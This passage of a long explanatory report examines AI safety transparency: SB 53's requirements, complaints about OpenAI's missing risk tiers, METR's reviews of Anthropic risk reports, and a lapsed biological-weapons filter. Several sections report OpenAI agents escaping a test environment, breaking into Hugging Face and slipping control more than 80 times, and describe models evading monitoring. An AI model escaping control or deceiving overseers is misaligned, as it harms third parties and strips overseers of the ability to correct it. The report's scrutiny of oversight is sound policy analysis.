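Google relied on its own interpretation of when a model was deployed, and OpenAI relied on its own interpretation of which models were at the frontier. The promise left them free to do so, and no body could rule on what the terms meant, so critics could call the interpretations self-serving but could not overturn them.

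### What the scoring exercises found

Individual disputes are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but several research groups have tried to measure its transparency. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team led from Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their leading models, what those models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may come from changes to the index, because the researchers revised their questions and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. The two averages therefore do not show how much less any one company disclosed.

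The December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues scores twelve companies' safety frameworks on what the companies say they will do. It includes the passages and reasoning behind each score, so a company that disagrees can dispute it. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so the immaturity of the science only partly explains the low scores.

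The gap was widest in risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75 per cent there, while the median company scored 20. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. They concluded that the documents were more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account.

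Scores like these measure what a company has written. Google had a safety framework before the French summit, as it had promised, but was still late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scorer working from published documents also can't tell whether a figure is right. In its April card, Google reported that the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro broke its content rules on image prompts 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In its May card, the improvement for the same model over the same predecessor was 0.8 points. For text prompts, the reported improvement rose from 3.6 points to 7. Google said it had introduced better evaluations and that the results were not directly comparable, which may well be true. But an index that awards a point for publishing these results would award it to both cards, and no reader could work out from either card how often the model broke the rules.

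An index can also reward the wrong effort, because a company can raise its score by writing a fuller document, which is easier than changing how it tests its models. Even so, the framework scores make it harder for a company to weaken a promise unnoticed, because someone has recorded the old wording.

### Reporting at the end of 2026

The large developers now publish much more than Google did in April 2025. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had disclosed by mid-October 2026 about whether people can still oversee a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. All three had admitted to problems. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well overseers could monitor GPT-6 Astra this way. Google wrote in a dedicated safety and security report on Gemini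 4 Argon that monitoring was harder than with its past models, though the reasoning was still legible.

The companies disclosed these unwelcome findings about their newest models without a newspaper having to expose them first. But the findings still rest mainly on the developers' private tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat. None of the three companies reported all five indicators that Davies and Bearman consider most useful, although each indicator had appeared in at least one company's reports. OpenAI's admission drew heavy criticism, and the company released the model anyway.

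xAI was not part of that comparison. The clearest change for xAI since Grok 4 is a legal one, because SB 53 now requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model. The law has already led to a complaint against OpenAI.

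## California's SB 53 and the complaint against OpenAI

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some of them reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public. The legislature therefore made reporting compulsory and made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety rules.

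### Who the law covers

The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. The act also prohibits smaller developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers.

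These definitions would have narrowed the disputes of 2025. OpenAI could not have exempted GPT-4.1 by calling it "not a frontier model" if training it had taken that much computing power. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to others for use, so Google would have struggled to call a release to all its free users an experiment. It might have tried to use the one exception, which covers models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation. But outsiders have to estimate the computing power, because only the developer knows it exactly. The legislature seems to have seen this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to consider in its annual review of the definitions whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

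### What a large developer must do

The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer chooses what to promise on each subject and must then keep those promises. It may change the framework at any time without official approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

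The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

The developer's own framework determines when a modified model needs a new report, which gives the developer a lot of discretion. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a case from February 2026, writing for the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Google updated a mode of Gemini 3 called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations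 applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible, but only Google's records could confirm it.

A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

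Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and mostly requires actual harm. It covers catastrophic harm, and the theft or loss of control of a model if someone is killed or hurt. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

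In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so OpenAI's duty to report probably depended on the deception clause and on what the test was designed to provoke. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report. The Office's annual summaries begin in 2027 and will be anonymous.

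OpenAI asked for a stricter law the following month. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted an amendment requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security. SB 53 contains no such duty. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its own tighter controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The amendment would impose similar expenses on its rivals, though it may still be sensible.

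The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover breaking the framework itself, so a company that does so because it sincerely misread its own promise can still be in violation.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

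The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The rules don't list journalists among the people an employee may tell. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

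The fine can be up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so a campaign group that finds a violation has to persuade him to act.

### What officials can check

Officials can enforce some of these duties simply by reading what a company has published. For the rest they need the company's records.

| Duty | Visible from the documents | Visible only from inside the company |
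|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it covers the ten subjects | Whether staff follow it |
| Publish a report by release day | Whether it is on time and has the required summaries | Whether the results are accurate and complete |
| Send summaries of internal risk | Whether one arrived on schedule | Whether it leaves out a worrying assessment |
| Report critical incidents | Whether a publicly known incident has a report | Incidents that nobody outside noticed |
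| Justify changes to the framework | Whether a justification exists | Whether it is the real reason |
| Make no false statements | Contradictions between public statements | Contradictions with private test results |
| Justify redactions | Whether the company gave a reason | Whether the hidden passage needed protection |

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in November 2025 that "SB 53 lacks verification". Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI opposed copying the law nationally, and Newsom himself had said that the bill "does a little, not enough". FPF's *California's SB 53* reports that other critics feared the requirements would burden developers and hold back innovation.

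A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, read SB 53 more favourably, as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature cited in the act. Several contributors have since joined organisations that the law concerns: one is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser is at OpenAI.

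The act's wording supports the critics on the main point. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but no clause lets it demand test records, interview staff or test a model. Companies must keep unredacted documents for five years, but the act does not expressly give officials the right to see them. The Attorney General can use subpoenas and other investigative powers, but first needs a reason to suspect a violation. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, and mostly about whether to judge the law as it stands or as a first step.

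### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its first accusation under SB 53 six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the system card, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. It had never done this at a launch before. The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's approach to severe risks.

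The framework called for safeguards against misalignment when a model was rated "High" in cybersecurity. These were meant to catch a model that deceives its overseers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's defence that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous.

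Anyone could examine this part of the dispute without inside information by comparing the framework with the card. A court would have to decide whether the clarification changed OpenAI's promise or only explained it. If it changed the promise, OpenAI arguably owed the public a revised framework and a justification within 30 days; otherwise, the company owed nothing more.

Outsiders were much less able to check OpenAI's factual claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently, which casts doubt on the claim but does not refute it.

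The Attorney General's office said it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The question came up again in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, when Fortune (2026) reported that experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for models used internally on a large scale.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and designated it as the company's safety framework under SB 53. The document also serves as OpenAI's public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. It lists four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

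On 14 September the Midas Project published an analysis alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had committed to placing each new model in a tier from one to three in every category. It had since released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of their system cards gave a tier in any category.

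OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. It had assessed the models under the older framework and rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level.

OpenAI promised less than the accusation implies. It says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defines three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. It defines none for harmful manipulation and calls its approach there "exploratory", so it is hard to argue that it broke a promise to assign one. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself.

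Even so, the remaining complaint has a reasonable legal basis. OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and that it documents the results in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that SB 53 requires. The act requires large developers to publish a summary of the results of any assessment they make under their frameworks. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, it should probably have published them, not just recorded them in a private document. If it didn't assign them, it would have to argue that tiers were inappropriate or impracticable for models it considered among the most capable in the world.

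OpenAI could also reply that it had given the same information under another name. This argument is fairly strong for cybersecurity, where the third tier describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. A reader who knows that Astra is "Critical" can guess that it belongs in that tier. The argument is weak for loss of control because, as the Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework has no such category, so a reader could not work out the missing rating for the danger that had just made headlines. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that companies could choose their own rules and only had to follow them.

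Nine ratings are missing, one for each of the three models in each of the three categories with defined tiers. The act doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted each missing rating as a separate violation, OpenAI would pay at most $9 million; if it counted one violation per report, the maximum would be $3 million.

The Midas Project could make this complaint without any access to OpenAI, because anyone with the framework and three system cards can see that a tier is missing. If OpenAI had written "loss of control: tier 2" in the Astra card, there would have been no such complaint, even if the tier was wrong. Under OpenAI's definitions, a tier 2 model can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests, while at tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. To decide between the two, an assessor would need the results of the monitoring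 tests, the logs of what the model did inside the company, and probably the model itself without its safeguards.

OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests. The same difficulty applies here, because some of those requests came from real use of OpenAI's products and only OpenAI has them.

Publishing a tier would still have had some value, because the ban on false statements applies only to what a company has stated. The Attorney General could later have compared a published "tier 2" with OpenAI's internal records. A case over a missing tier would be easier to win, but it would prove only that OpenAI left something out, not how dangerous Astra is.

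### What the Attorney General has done

By December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not announced a case seeking penalties under SB 53 over either complaint. He had used other laws to respond to the attack on Hugging Face.

By the end of September, Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that his department was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general, but does not name SB 53. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

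On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and endangering people with poorly supervised tests. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case.

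The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53. SB 53 provides only for a fine, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 also did not require a public report on the models that attacked Hugging Face, because they were experimental versions that OpenAI had not released.

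The complaint makes allegations that no one could have made from reading a system card. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

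These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General.

If the figure of 80 is accurate, official questioning revealed an important fact about OpenAI's internal conduct. But the subpoenas produced much less than Bonta wanted. He says OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that his office believes the full scope of the problem is still unknown. Investigations like this also start late, and this one could begin only after Hugging Face had suffered a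 break-in and noticed it.

### Does enforcing promises lead companies to promise less?

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own rules, so a company can reduce its legal risk by writing weaker ones. Violations are easiest to detect when the rules are precise. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding, but anyone could compare the two numbers. After that, a lawyer drafting a legally binding framework would have good reason to omit numerical limits.

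Anthropic's conduct fits this prediction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had tied specific dangerous abilities to specific safeguards, with a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher reports that the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had not placed under the law, even though it had endorsed SB 53.

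OpenAI separated its documents in a similar way. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and in May OpenAI designated a different document for the purposes of California law. On the page announcing that document, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The binding text is cautiously worded; for example, OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts.

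The law still covers the stricter documents in part. If a company says in a voluntary policy that it uses a safeguard when it doesn't, it may be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But it can drop the safeguard and say so without making a false statement or breaking a legal promise.

However, SB 53 may have made companies address more dangers, while committing themselves to less about each. OpenAI's binding framework covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not treat as separate categories. Regulation probably explains much of this difference, because SB 53 counts a model's escape from control as a catastrophic risk and OpenAI also wrote the document for the European code. Without those rules, the Midas Project would have had no loss-of-control tiers to ask for.

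Competition can also weaken companies' promises, even when the law is not the cause. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the core commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". SB 53's penalties are unlikely to be the reason, since Anthropic had designated a separate document for that law. We cannot know how detailed the compliance frameworks would have been without SB 53, and Gallagher writes for the group that brought the complaints. The timing of Anthropic's second document is suggestive, but the evidence covers only two companies.

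The fines are too small relative to these companies' revenue to fully explain their caution. Companies may worry more that investors and injured parties could cite a violation when suing them.

Strict promises can also affect what a company finds when it tests its models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because crossing a threshold could have forced a damaging slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. An outside check of the tests could guard against this pressure, but it would do little about weak promises. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is so easy to follow.

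Dean Ball, the adviser to the Carnegie report who now works at OpenAI, has defended the freedom that SB 53 gives companies. He argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to define the best safety standards, and that technologists should lead. Gallagher largely accepts his point about legislators but does not agree that the companies should lead. He compares the problem with accounting, where an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the rules that companies' accounts must follow.

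California has no equivalent board for AI. OpenAI could prevent the same complaint about its next model by publishing the tiers. It could also remove the references to the tiers from its framework and publish a justification within 30 days, and SB 53 gives no official the power to require the tiers.

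## Anthropic's risk reports compared with METR's reviews of them

Outsiders could see that OpenAI had left risk tiers out of its system cards, but they would have needed OpenAI's own evidence to judge whether a published tier was right. Since 2025, Anthropic has given this kind of evidence to one outsider, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR has read unredacted versions of Anthropic's risk reports and published its own verdicts on them, so readers can compare Anthropic's public statements with the conclusions of a reviewer that had seen more evidence. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes.

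### What the policy requires

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026. Each report describes the catastrophic threats Anthropic considers, what its models can do, how it guards against each threat and how much risk remains. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report of 14 August 2026 has 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July.

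Since version 3.0 dropped the earlier pledge to pause, a finding that a model has crossed a threshold leads mainly to further work. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic plans to record all critical development work when AI doubles the pace of its progress, and to use AI to search the records for threats from staff or models. It also plans to attempt ambitious security projects and test its safeguards more thoroughly than the outsiders it pays to find flaws do. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

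Anthropic doesn't have to submit every risk report to outside review. Zinner mentions such a review among the plans for the doubling threshold, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, can request one. The trust had not done so when the August report appeared, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's reviews have instead depended on agreements that Anthropic is free to refuse.

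### The February report and its staff survey

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR had seen the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and answers to METR's questions. It also found the small redactions justified on balance.

METR next reviewed documents that Anthropic was still correcting. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the February version and one of a revision that Anthropic had not yet made public. METR also wrote two reviews of a section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). In that section, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field was "very low".

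METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material from Anthropic, some of it supplied for an earlier review. METR judged that the February section did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the answers revealed little about the overall risk, because Anthropic had asked too few people and offered answer options that were too coarse. METR also criticised the framing of the questions, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

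Unanimous answers from a random sample of ten people don't rule out a quarter of the staff disagreeing. Suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and all ten say no. If a share *s* of the whole staff would say yes, the chance of getting ten noes is (1 − *s*)<sup>10</sup>, which stays above 5 per cent until *s* reaches about 26 per cent.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". If one of the ten noes in the invented survey were really a blank, the 26 per cent would become 28. This difference hardly affects the result, but a reader usually needs the raw answers to spot such a mistake.

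METR's objection to the argument itself was more important. Anthropic had focused on whether its models could fully automate research. But AI could greatly speed up research long before it can automate all of it, and METR pointed out that this could also add to the danger.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the necessary research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. The tests are the better evidence, since a company that had automated a field might keep quiet about it. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the February report did not give a careful reader good reason to believe it.

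METR's second review covers the changes Anthropic planned to make to the text. METR still recommends the first review to readers because it covers the original report. METR had also asked Anthropic to improve its surveys and to report other evidence, especially early signs of faster progress.

By August, Anthropic was reporting more evidence of that sort. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. An unreleased model called Model 2 found 62.8 per cent of them, compared with 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. The August report also discussed how much AI was speeding up research, which METR had found missing in February.

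### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR reviewed two sections of the August report, on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review, but did neither. For the section on automated research, METR received the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it.

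The second review mainly concerned the doubling threshold. To meet it, Anthropic must make, or expect to make, two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the ordinary pace is the fastest Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to its research. AI's contribution, and not just extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly explain much of the increase. Doubling each researcher's productivity is not enough, because someone who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for a model to finish training.

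In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one early indicator.

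A company working at 1.97 times the ordinary pace makes 23.64 months of ordinary progress in a year, compared with 24 months at the threshold. The difference is about 11 days of ordinary progress, far too little for anyone to measure reliably. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it is also true of 1.2, and a reader of the public report couldn't tell which was closer to the actual figure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would have revealed hardly anything more about how Anthropic achieved the speed-up, so commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for avoiding it.

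In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the real danger arrives. According to the August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic most fears progress that feeds on itself until a year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in computing power, and a doubling would be an early sign of that.

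METR objected to the emphasis of Anthropic's public report but did not accuse the company of lying. KSL quotes METR as saying that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed in July. Anthropic had written down its doubts and an outside evaluator had read them, but the public got a firmer statement.

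The Attorney General would need the private report to bring a case over this wording under SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements, and would have to show that the difference mattered. The public could not have known in August that there was a difference.

Anthropic can also change a threshold between reports. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in August that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Those models would arguably have met the old threshold. The narrower definition may be justified, but a reviewer who checks only whether a model meets the current threshold would miss the change.

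The closest thing to an independent check of the redactions was a review by Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5. Anthropic gave an instance of the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The review, produced after 24 minutes, called the misalignment section largely faithful but criticised part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not restore the incident. The criticisms are more useful than the praise, which is worth little coming from the company's own product, because Anthropic had good reason to leave them out.

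### From the September card to the November filing

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its September card for Opus 5.5, where it reported no sustained doubling due to AI, and about 1.7 in a later card for Haiku, a smaller model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated about 1.9 by November, with newer unreleased models in the data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's figures may be higher partly because of which models they include.

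Anthropic's position changed several times in three months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Private risk report | Just below a factor of 2, plausibly above it |
| 14 August | Public risk report | Not yet a factor of 2 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5, with no sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
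| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

The last two statements, made a day apart, do not strictly contradict each other. Zinner explains that the card concerned one model, while in the filing Anthropic relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows a determination based on forecasts because measured results lag behind the research that produced them, and a company that waited for them might act too late. But such a determination is even harder for outsiders to check than one based on past results. Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when it expected it.

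Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that it might be about to meet the threshold. METR's review came out on 5 November, and Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November. Because the warning came before the review, the timing doesn't show that the review forced the declaration. METR could have influenced the warning too, as it had been working with Anthropic since August, but the stricter liability for statements in a prospectus gave the company a separate reason to be careful.

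Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote on the day of METR's review that many of its conclusions matched his own. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would help other developers go faster too, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the causes of the speed-up, but a much less convincing one for hiding its approximate size, which METR has now published anyway.

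No pledge required Anthropic to pause when it met the threshold, but on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. It accepts that some delay probably took place, because Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned one of more than a month. A company can evidently slow down without a binding promise, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

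### Eleven months without the biological filter

METR's reviews covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but the most concrete failure in the August report was in the part on biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But from May 2025, when it first released models with this protection, until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic left it to its vendors to vet them, and admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it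 worries about, who might make known weapons.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that it switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no alarming entries reached reviewers.

The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people make known biological and chemical weapons as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. It had closed the gap by April but did not change the February rating to "low" until August, so the public relied on an outdated rating for about four months after the fix.

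In April an outside tip had alerted Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them unauthorised access to several models. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the most capable, without its biological filter. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The investigation may have led staff to the missing classifiers, but this is a guess based only on both problems ending in the same month.

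To check whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to scan everything people typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because most conversations were short and building a weapon would take sustained help.

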